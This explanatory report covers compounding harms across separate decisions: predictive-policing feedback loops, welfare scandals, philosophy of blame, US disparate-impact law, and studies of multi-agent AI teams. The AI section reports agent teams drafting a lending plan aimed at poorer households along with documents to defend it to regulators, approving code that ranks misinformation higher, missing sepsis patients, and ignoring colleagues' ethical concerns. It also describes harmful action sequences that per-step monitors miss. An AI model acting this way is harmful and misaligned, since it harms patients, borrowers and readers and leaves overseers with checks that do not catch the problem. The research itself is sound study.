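Feedback can also distort the data while the people stay the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. Software picks the area at random, with odds proportional to the crimes recorded there, and any crime the officer finds is added to the records. If visits find a crime 10 percent of the time in area A and 11 percent of the time in area B, the patrols eventually go almost entirely to B. Each visit to B tends to add slightly more records than a visit to A, and those records lead to more visits to B.

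Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the software never detects this. If the records start with one crime in each area, the long-run share of patrols sent to area A is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is there. The formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives the following results for crime rates of 10 and 11 percent:

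| Weight given to crimes found on patrol | Share of patrols sent to area A |
|---|---|
| 0% (residents' reports only) | 48% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 100% (no reports) | 0% |

The correct share is 48 percent. With rates this close, the distortion is severe only if police find nearly all the recorded crimes themselves, which is more plausible for drug offences than for burglaries. The fault also lies in one component, the software, which treats recorded crimes as if they were all the crimes that happened. An auditor could discover this without studying any other service. The bank in Liu and colleagues' model is closer to a harm of composition, because it passes its fairness test and the damage appears only in the next round.

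### Which scandals had a faulty part?

In several welfare scandals, linked records and decisions drove people into debt. In most of them, at least one component was plainly faulty, although the harm looks like the result of combining acceptable decisions.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran between 2015 and 2019, combined the tax office's annual income figures with what welfare claimants had reported every two weeks. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13. Both records could be accurate. But the scheme's software spread the A$26,000 evenly over the year, which made it look as if the person had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits and owed money back. Anyone who compared the result with the person's payslips could have found that the averaging was at fault. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the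 scheme was neither fair nor legal.

The Dutch childcare benefits affair also fails the strict definition. The tax authority ran an anti-fraud policy that relied on a risk-detection algorithm. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) estimates that the authority wrongly treated 26,000 benefit recipients as deliberate frauds. *The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) explains that a 2014 act made such mistakes more costly by imposing high penalties even for administrative errors. It also reports that a parliamentary committee found in 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

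A later inquiry also criticised the press and the country's highest administrative court, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Several parts failed, and each failure made the others worse. Since admitting fault, the state has struggled to work out whom it harmed. NL Times (2026), citing its sources, reported that about 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation as victims.

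Dutch courts have found faults in systems that link separate services. A Belgian who worked in the Netherlands but lived in Belgium could not get DigiD, the Dutch digital identity, so she couldn't view her pension overview online and had only limited access to the tax authority's online services. Maastricht University's *Dutch court rules* reports that a judge found the conditions for getting DigiD discriminated against cross-border workers. The Hague District Court (2020) struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a government system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible fraud, partly because outsiders could not adequately check how it worked.

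A US tenant-screening case is harder to classify. As Chien and colleagues describe it, renters in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose software scores rental applicants partly on their credit. They alleged that the software disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. The credit scores may have been accurate, and a landlord has some reason to care about past debts. But the renters also alleged that SafeRent judged voucher holders improperly, since a voucher guarantees the landlord a monthly payment. If they were right, an auditor could have found the fault by examining SafeRent's software alone. The company settled for $2.28 million in 2024 and agreed to change its software, so the case ended without a ruling on where the fault lay.

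The Dutch population register is probably the closest match to the strict definition. Peeters and Widlak (2018), in *The digital cage*, use the term "administrative exclusion" for what can happen to people when many agencies rely on the same registry data. Widlak's *The Digital Cage* tells the story of Esther, whose job takes her abroad so often that she loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her voting rights. A city has good reason to remove former residents from its register, and a parking office has good reason to reserve permits for residents. Every office may therefore have followed a defensible rule.

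However, it is debatable whether someone who travels for work has stopped living at home. If the city got this wrong, it made an ordinary mistake that other offices copied. Widlak also tells of Saskia, who fell into debt from fines for not having her stolen car inspected. An official who looked carefully at a single fine could have seen the problem. Widlak blames "ignorance and negligence" in how the state built these systems, so he wouldn't call all the parts acceptable. Two stories also can't show how often this happens.

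Well-known cases are probably a poor guide to how often separate decisions combine to harm someone, because courts and inquiries usually look for someone who broke a rule. If every office followed reasonable rules, a complaint against any one of them would probably fail, and nobody may ever list the person's losses in one place.

### Has anyone done wrong?

Suppose the employer in the worked example learns that it turns away half of the applicants whom both the bank and the landlord refused. It could instead ignore earlier refusals and turn away 10 percent of all applicants. The number of people refused by all three would fall from 15 to 3, and the employer would also refuse 28 fewer people who had one earlier refusal. But to hire the same number, it would have to refuse 40 more people who had no earlier refusals. Philosophers disagree about what the employer owes the 15 people whom all three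 refused.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that people can suffer an injustice even if nobody is to blame for it. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. Sandy works at a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but flats near the mall cost too much and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years.

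Sandy uses her savings for a down payment on a car, which lets her consider a small flat 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord then asks for a deposit of three months' rent, as most landlords there do. She can't pay it and may become homeless.

Young argues that this is an injustice, not just bad luck, because many people's ordinary choices predictably produce a shortage of affordable housing. But nobody can trace Sandy's situation to particular choices, so Young thinks it would be wrong to blame the landlord, the developer or the people who buy the new flats. She argues instead that everyone who takes part in the housing market shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. Young would still blame a bank for redlining or a landlord for neglecting a building.

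So the employer isn't necessarily wrong to refuse one of the 15, but it would be wrong to do nothing about the pattern. It could, for instance, work with banks and landlords on a joint appeals process, or support a law that limits how long a refusal stays on record.

One objection is that an outcome can be bad without being unjust. Young explicitly assumes that Sandy's situation is an injustice, but someone who thinks injustice requires a wrongdoer could call it a misfortune. More data about housing wouldn't settle that disagreement. One reply is Creel's argument about arrangements that people could reasonably reject, which applies to the whole arrangement and doesn't depend on finding a culprit.

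Another objection is that a duty may not bind anyone if everyone shares it. Young considers the complaint that her view makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She replies that people should address violations of basic rights first, and that a person's responsibility depends on their connection to the injustice, their power, their privilege and their interest in change. So a national screening company should do more than a landlord with two flats. But Young leaves each of them to judge how to act, and it is hard to say when a company has done too little.

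Derek Parfit takes a stricter view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom causes one victim severe pain by turning up a machine a thousand notches. Later, each torturer instead turns up all thousand victims' machines by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that the torturers still act wrongly, because each knowingly adds to a set of acts that together cause great harm.

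On this view, an employer that knows about the earlier refusals can't excuse itself by saying that its refusal is only one of several. But the comparison is imperfect, because the torturers have no good reason for what they do, whereas an employer with few jobs has to turn some people away. A job refusal also usually makes a noticeable difference by itself. Parfit's case fits better when hundreds of companies each lower a person's credit score by a tiny amount.

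Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, replied in 2011 that a thousand notches can't add up to agony unless at least some of them make a difference. Each torturer therefore risks doing real harm. If so, the employer would only have to estimate how much harm its own refusal is likely to do to someone who has already been turned away twice.

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) proposes a duty not to compound injustice, which applies to one decision maker at a time. A decision compounds an injustice if it relies on an earlier wrong, or on that wrong's direct effects, and makes the harm worse. For example, a life insurer charges Amy more because her partner's abuse makes her more likely to die during the policy. In another example, a lender rejects Darnell for poor credit that may result from employers' discrimination against him. Better data wouldn't solve either problem, since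 Amy really is at higher risk and Darnell's credit really is poor.

Hellman treats compounding an injustice as a reason against a decision, but not an absolute ban. The employer would have to ask why the bank and the landlord refused an applicant. If the landlord discriminated by race, the employer has a reason to disregard that refusal. The employer will rarely know for certain, and Hellman says it should act on the best evidence it has. She accepts that the duty may help only applicants who are slightly less qualified than their competitors.

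But if both earlier refusals were acceptable, there is no earlier injustice to compound. Hellman's duty therefore covers a harm of composition in the strict sense only if it extends to misfortunes, a possibility Hellman is open to but less confident about.

Even a decision maker who accepts the duty may be unable to act on it alone. If one insurer charges Amy the average price and spreads the cost over its other customers, some of them will leave for cheaper rivals. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding every insurer may be necessary, and cites a count of forty-two US states that prohibit at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

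## Does a team of aligned AI agents stay aligned?

Banks, landlords and insurers have different owners, so none of them can redesign the whole arrangement alone. A team of AI agents often has one operator, who picks the model, writes each agent's instructions and decides which agents can exchange messages. In several experiments, teams followed the developer's specification less well than the same model did when working alone, although an operator might expect them to do as well or better because the agents can check one another's work. In other experiments there was little difference, and the result depended heavily on the model and the task.

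### One agent against an organisation

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams built on the same language model. The researchers call a team an "AI organization" if its agents have different roles, communicate and share a goal. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in the main tests.

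Ten of the 12 tasks are to write a consultant's proposal to a client. Each is based on conduct that a US federal agency had acted against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. In the organisation, managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and simulates their discussion before writing its own proposal, so role-playing alone can't easily explain a difference between the two.

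In the other two tasks, a project manager divides the writing of a program among coding agents, which approve one another's code. One program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one. The other recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false stories tend to attract more views.

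Shen and colleagues give every result a business score and an ethics score, both from 0 to 1. For proposals, language models grade the ethics using eight principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. For software, the researchers run the program and count missed sepsis cases or false articles. The ethics score therefore measures how well a result meets a stated standard, and they don't claim it measures ethics in general.

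With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one scenario, a bank wants more profit from consumer lending, and its most profitable customers are often poorer households and members of certain minorities. The single agent refused to target them and suggested helping borrowers improve their finances. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. In their blog post on the experiment, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics in this scenario, while the organisation averaged 0.8 and 0.35.

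Language models might give higher scores to cautious wording, so the researchers also paid people to rate 74 proposals without telling them which system wrote each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company carried out the proposal. Proposals from organisations averaged 0.38, and those from single agents averaged 0.72. If 0 and 1 mark the ends of the four-level scale, these averages are close to "moderate concern" and "minor or no concern". Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters were ethics specialists, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain.

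Refusals explain part of the difference, because a refusal usually gets a near-perfect ethics score and single agents refused more often. On the original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points. Excluding refusals, they still led by 2.27 points, or 78 percent of the full gap.

### How a constraint gets lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two patterns that could explain the gap. The first comes from dividing the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns about the proposals, but agents assigned to web searches or financial projections completed their tasks without mentioning any. The manager's instructions for a subtask often left out limits that applied to the whole job. Single agents saw the whole problem and usually considered these limits.

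The second pattern is that agents fail to correct each other. In the consultancy, agents working on their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the code. One reviewer had written a more balanced ranking method but still approved another agent's method that promoted misinformation.

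In another run of the news task, one agent on the team wrote documentation saying that the program should limit misinformation, but another wrote ranking code that moves an article up the list if it looks false. Of the 50 articles the team's program recommended, 88 percent were misinformation, compared with 20 percent for the single agent's program. The team's articles also attracted more views, 4.1 million compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's.

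This run doesn't meet the strict definition of a harm of composition, because anyone who compared the ranking code with the documentation would find the fault. The lending proposal doesn't meet it either, because the agent that wrote the final text broke the specification. These cases show that an agent can pass a test when working alone and then behave differently when it receives a narrower task or messages from other agents. The strict definition fits better when every agent completes a reasonable subtask and nobody is assigned to check the finished product.

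### Does a better model close the gap?

Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had specifically evaluated for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows how far organisations fell below single agents on the ethics score, in hundredths:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 48 | 4.5 |
| Sepsis care | 15 | 0.7 |
| News recommendation | 14 | 14 |

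In consultancy and sepsis care, switching from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 almost eliminated the gap between single agents and organisations, and the organisations' business advantage nearly disappeared too. A few consultancy runs still scored very low, for example on a request to influence election sentiment. In news recommendation, the newer model raised the scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, 0.21, so the gap did not narrow. However, an organisation using Opus 4.5 scored higher than a single agent using Opus 4.1.

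Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed none. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in organisations, which left little room for a gap. Judging a GPT model by Claude's constitution may be unfair, so the researchers also built a rubric from OpenAI's own specification. With that rubric, they found differences in only some scenarios, including 1.4 points on the lending task. GPT-5 mini's organisations often failed to format their emails correctly and were worse at the business tasks than its single agents.

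The GPT results are evidence against a general rule that teams are less aligned. They don't show that a competent team would preserve good behaviour, because one model behaved poorly alone and the other could barely work in a team. An earlier version of the paper was titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. The current title uses "can be" instead of "are", which fits these results better.

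#### Later models

A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes the Opus 4.5 result look less like the start of a trend. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the two software tasks to teams of one project manager and eight coders. They measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases the program caught, or the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Single agents led teams by this many percentage points:

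| Claude model | Sepsis care | News recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the sepsis task, so an operator who tested its teams only on news would have had little warning about sepsis. The sepsis figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, because the coders here didn't approve one another's work.

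The researchers designed the sepsis task so that no program could both catch 95 percent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Among 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Discharging a patient costs $500 and treating one costs $4,000, so the budget covers only 14 treatments. Catching 95 percent of the cases would take 27 treatments and cost at least $1,445 per patient. A low safety score could therefore mean that the team had put the budget first.

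That can't fully explain the Mythos Preview result. One of the remedies described below raised its teams' average by 84 percentage points, so the ordinary teams caught at most 16 percent of cases on average, about four of the 28. A perfect program could have caught 14 within the budget. The teams therefore missed many more patients than the budget required, which suggests that they delivered a bad program without noticing.

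Both experiments built each Claude team from copies of one model, but *Emergence World* (2026) warns that a model judged safe alone may behave unsafely among agents from several companies. Anthropic has also released newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which it calls its most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit. The sepsis results are a reason not to assume that such progress carries over to teams.

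An informal LessWrong post, *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, describes how some later Claude models work together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos mostly avoided conflicting edits by working on separate files, but this might leave the combined program unchecked. The post adds that the agents were so alike that if one took a bad action, the rest were likely to repeat it.

### Putting one agent in charge of the whole

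Srinivasan and colleagues suspected "diffusion of responsibility", the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. A coding agent that stays within its assigned module is following instructions, and one that rewrote other agents' work without permission could also cause harm. But if every coding agent stays within its module, it might be that none of them runs the finished program on real data.

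They used another Claude model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, seen harmful results and tried to fix them. On sepsis, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models, but only 4 points higher when runs with the same three behaviours were compared. On news, the same comparison reduced the gap by 16 percent, so something else must explain most of it. The sepsis result is a correlation. The model reading the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

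The researchers then tried several remedies. Reviews did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were dedicated agents, fellow coders or the project manager, and even when their instructions told them to look for safety problems. Giving every coder personal responsibility for safety didn't reliably work either. Two other ideas did better. One made a single coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file. The other had the project manager write a safety document for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

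| Arrangement | Sepsis care | News recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 | 4 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety document | 15 | 5 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 9 |
| One agent alone | 24 | 12 |

On the sepsis task, a team with both remedies caught more cases than an agent working alone. On the news task, it recovered about two-thirds of the lost performance. The safety document seems to have made the coders more cautious, since it improved the results without making any agent more likely to test the program. A team's alignment may therefore depend on a line in its instructions that an evaluation of the model alone would not include.

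### Do groups of models become more biased?

Fairness researchers have asked a similar question about groups of models that discuss a decision. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, had groups of three different models predict whether people earned more than $50,000 or were a credit risk. The models read one another's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds, which almost always ended in agreement. One measure of bias was the gap between the group's accuracy for men and for women. Three groups predicting income produced these gaps, in percentage points:

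| Group | Members working alone | After discussion (two formats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first group became more biased than any of its members, and the second became less biased than any of its members. Across all groups, discussion usually helped a little. Compared with a member working alone, the median change in the accuracy gap was a fall of 3 percent for income and 8 percent for credit. But in the worst 5 percent of comparisons the gap grew by at least 38 percent for income and 45 percent for credit, and in the worst 1 percent it more than doubled. On another measure, which compares how often a positive prediction is correct for men and for women, the largest increases were about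 tenfold.

These figures probably overstate how unpredictable the groups are. The income test used 488 people. If two-thirds were men, and the group was right and a member wrong, or the reverse, on 8 percent of people, chance alone would typically shift the difference between their accuracy gaps by about 2.7 points, as large as most of the changes in the first two rows. The extreme percentages also come from few cases, since 12 groups of three allow at most 72 comparisons for income. A tenfold increase may also be a rise from 0.5 to 5 points. The experiment supports testing the group as well as its members, but a larger sample might show much smaller changes.

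#### Planted bias

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, told some agents to favour male or female students in borderline cases, then asked the system to predict who would fail a course. They measured the effect like this:

bias strength = (fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate) + (rise in the other group's rate)

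If the instruction lowers the favoured group's rate from 30 to 20 percent and raises the other's from 30 to 35 percent, the bias strength is 0.15.

Their largest system has three language-model agents and an ordinary statistical model. One agent explains patterns in the data and another makes a prediction. If this prediction agrees with the statistical model's, the system uses the statistical result. If they disagree, a third agent acts as judge. Wu and colleagues say that biasing all the agents produces more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their results for mathematics students, with instructions to favour women, show this for only two of the five models:

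| Model | Sum of separate effects | All three agents biased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

Only Gemini 3's excess is clearly larger than the margins of error. The system's design may explain this excess. If only the predicting agent is biased, it causes disagreements that a neutral judge can settle fairly. If only the judge is biased, few disagreements reach it. When both are biased, the predicting agent creates disagreements and the judge settles them in the same direction. These agents had instructions to discriminate, so the study shows more about how a system spreads bias than about how fair agents produce it.

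#### Arguing with a biased agent

An aligned agent can partly restrain a biased one. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents spend three rounds debating how to share scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One follows an ethical theory, and the other has either no special instructions or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The researchers ran 600 debates with the open models Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

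One of the theories, from the philosopher John Rawls, is that an arrangement should be judged by how well it treats the worst-off person. When the aligned agent followed this theory and debated an agent without special instructions, its final plan gave the worst-off patient 67 percent of the kinds of care they needed. When it debated a biased agent instead, the figure fell to 59 percent. The biased agent's own final plan gave its worst-off patient 6 percent.

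Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce fairness that neither agent would reach alone. They also say that the aligned agent moderates the biased one without converting it. The results fit this second claim better, because the two final plans remained far apart. A hospital would still need a rule for choosing between them. The measure also sets a low threshold, counting a need as met if the patient gets any amount of the resource, even one hour of nursing.

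### Does the pattern of interaction matter more than the model?

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that safety depends mainly on "topology", meaning which agents see whose work, in what order, and how the system combines their answers. The paper's full title adds that safety does not depend on "model scale or alignment".

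Researchers had four AI agents, acting as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assess 5,760 invented loan applications. In one design, each agent read the earlier agents' opinions and the last one decided. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders, keeping the instructions and applications the same. With a small model, approval rates ranged from 67 percent to over 95 percent depending on the order. With a larger model, of 70 billion parameters, they varied by 14 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives wider ranges, of 59 points for small models and more than 21 for large ones, so the exact size of the effect is unclear.

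Approval was lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did. Larger models agreed with earlier agents more than 99.9 percent of the time and almost never corrected an error. If every agent follows the first opinion, the choice of who speaks first largely decides the outcome. Small changes in wording also affected decisions. Denials rose by 23 percent when an agent described a risk as "slightly elevated but acceptable" rather than stating the same facts neutrally.

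This is good evidence that order can matter, but the paper's other main test contradicts its title. When the four agents voted separately and a fifth combined their votes, the small model approved about 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those from people with poor credit. The 70-billion-parameter model approved 75 percent of people with poor credit and 90 percent of those with good credit. Changing the model largely fixed the problem, even though the agents interacted in the same way.

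The Opus 4.5 result also counts against the claim. When Shen and colleagues changed the model but not the organisation, the gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared in consultancy and sepsis care. They also sampled 90 consultancies and found that size, roles and connections had little effect on ethics scores, while the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics had a much larger effect. But the news result supports part of the claim, since a better model raised scores for both single agents and organisations without narrowing the gap.

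Figures from Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on the task. In sepsis care, the choice of model explained 5 percent of the variation in safety scores, and how the work was organised explained another 16 percent. For news, the figures were 24 and 6 percent. The arrangements also differed in their instructions and documents, so the 16 percent can't be attributed only to who communicated with whom. The three ways of organising reviews changed who checked whose work, but none reliably helped.

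The lending agents had fixed, opposing priorities and passed along a single decision, which may explain why order had a large effect. Software teams divide a job into parts, so giving one agent responsibility for the whole may matter more than the order of messages. Predicting safety well requires knowing both the model and the pattern of interaction.

### Harmless steps, harmful sequence

A single agent can also produce a harmful result through steps that each look acceptable. Suppose a personnel assistant may report a team's average salary but must never reveal anyone's pay. In May it reports an average of $60,000 for five people. A sixth person joins, and in June the assistant reports an average of $62,000. Each report is allowed, but together they break the rule about individual pay, because anyone who reads both can work out that the newcomer earns $72,000 (6 × 62,000 − 5 × 60,000).

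A filter that checks each answer separately would approve both answers. To catch the problem, it would need a record of earlier answers and a way to calculate what the answers reveal together. Differential privacy keeps a running total of how much published statistics reveal, but most rules for agents have no equivalent.

Other sequences are easier to stop. Suppose an agent is allowed to delete old backups while the main database is intact, and to rebuild the database while a backup exists. If it deletes the last backup on Monday and starts rebuilding on Tuesday, a failed rebuild could destroy the only copy. A checker that uses only a list of permitted actions would allow both steps, but one that also checks the current state of the system would detect on Tuesday that no backup exists. Rebuilding without a backup was unsafe in itself, so the first checker's fault is in how it judges a single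 step.

*Workerville* (2026) notes that early safety tests for agents already included "dangerous action chains". But a chain may contain a step that is dangerous by itself, and a system can catch that step without recognising harmful combinations. A better test would first confirm that every step passes when judged alone, then check whether the agent or its monitor stops the full sequence. People can also exploit such combinations deliberately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes the available defences as limited.

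## Does the law judge each step or the final outcome?

US employment law mostly judges hiring one step at a time. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking rule excludes far more of one group than another and the employer can't justify the rule. An applicant who sues over disparate impact usually has to name the step that caused the gap.

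### The particular practice

A disparate-impact case has three stages, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers. The applicant must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

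The Supreme Court insisted on the first requirement in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Most workers on an Alaska salmon company's cannery lines were nonwhite, and most of its other workers were white. The Court held that the workers couldn't rely on this imbalance alone and had to identify the practice responsible for it. It feared that employers would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid lawsuits. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement.

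The 1991 law also makes an exception that allows a court to treat a decision process as one practice if an applicant can show that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A memorandum that Congress designated as the law's legislative history gives the example of height and weight requirements that together serve as a measure of strength. A model that merges fifty facts about an applicant into one score would probably qualify too. A résumé screen followed by a separate interview probably wouldn't, at least if the employer recorded who passed each.

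### A fair total and an unfair test

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a process with an unfair step and a favourable final result. A Connecticut state agency had provisionally promoted four Black employees to supervisor. They did the job for almost two years but failed the written test they had to pass to keep it. The agency chose from those who passed based mainly on past work and supervisors' recommendations. It also applied what an appeals court called an affirmative-action program, a description the state disputed.

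| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who took the test | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, but the later choices more than offset the disparity. The state argued that this final result, or "bottom line", was a complete defence.

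The Court rejected the argument by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects "any individual" from losing an opportunity because of race. If the test didn't measure skills that supervisors need, the 22 Black candidates who failed it lost their chance at promotion for no good reason, and promoting 11 others didn't make up for that. The state could still try to show that the test was related to the job, so the Court did not find it unlawful.

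Brennan also cited an earlier case in which an employer refused to hire women with preschool children. Women without young children made up 75 to 80 percent of the people in that job, but the Court still held that the rule violated Title VII unless it was a genuine requirement of the job. The employer's overall figures for women looked excellent, as did those of the advertiser whose audience was balanced by sex but included no mothers.

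Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, accepted that Title VII exists to protect individuals, but the four employees had proved their case with figures about a group, so he thought the state should be able to answer with figures about the same group. He is right that the group figures don't show whether any of the four would have passed a better test. But his rule would let an employer repair its totals after somebody sues. The Connecticut agency made its promotions more than a year after the employees went to court and about a month before the trial.

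Federal agencies had already adopted a version of Powell's approach in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which also contain the four-fifths rule. If an employer's whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not act against one component of it. If it does, the employer should examine each component. The agencies described this as a policy about which cases to pursue, and they said that a person rejected because of one component could still sue over that component.

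### Could an applicant challenge the whole chain?

*Teal* doesn't settle the opposite situation, in which every step passes but the overall result fails. An example is the company with four hiring stages, where women pass each stage at 85 percent of the men's rate and are hired at about half the men's rate.

If the company is large, a rejected woman may be able to sue over the first stage alone, because a gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still be statistically significant. If 600 of 1,000 men and 510 of 1,000 women pass the first stage, the gap scores about 4.0 on the significance test described earlier, roughly twice the usual threshold of 1.96. The company would reply that the gap is too small to matter in practice, since the women's pass rate is 85% of the men's.

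With 200 men and 200 women, the company hires about 26 men and 14 women. The overall hiring gap has a score of 2.0, just over the threshold, but the first stage scores only 1.8 and the later stages score less. A woman challenging the process would have her best evidence about the process as a whole, so she would want to use the exception for elements that can't be separated. The company could defeat that argument by producing its records for each stage. An employer that keeps good records may therefore be safer from a challenge to its whole process than one that keeps none.

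She could also argue that making applicants pass four stages in a row is itself a particular practice. The Uniform Guidelines give this some support because they define a selection procedure to include a combination of measures. The employer would then have to justify using all four stages, and she could propose a shorter process that works equally well. But the Office of Legal Counsel thinks applicants must prove that the practice itself, and not "other employer practices", caused the gap. It also reasons that an employer can't defend itself unless it knows which practice it has to justify. The employer could use both points to insist that she choose one stage.

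An applicant can therefore challenge the whole chain, but the challenge looks weak when the stages are separate and well documented. It is also limited to one employer. If ten employers reject her, she can challenge each of the ten hiring processes, but Title VII gives her no separate claim about the combined result.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The federal government has largely abandoned disparate-impact cases. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, told the EEOC to take "appropriate action" to eliminate such claims from its enforcement work, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC dropped the disparate-impact theory as a result. Seyfarth Shaw adds that this makes it difficult for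 the EEOC to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. Most of the hiring software discussed so far falls into that category, since few vendors set out to exclude anyone.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would also make private cases harder to win. It treats aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements as presumptively related to the job, so employers could be liable only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness." Under that standard, the Connecticut test would probably have been lawful. The department argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by race, which the government is not allowed to encourage. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it.

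Former leaders of the federal agencies replied that the Supreme Court has let both parts of Title VII operate together for decades. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case and ignores how the majority resolved the conflict.

The opinion doesn't change the statute. Courts owe it no deference, and the Uniform Guidelines remain in effect until the EEOC formally withdraws them, as the law firm Jackson Walker's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* points out. The EEOC expects that withdrawing them won't affect how other agencies apply them, according to the National Law Review. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

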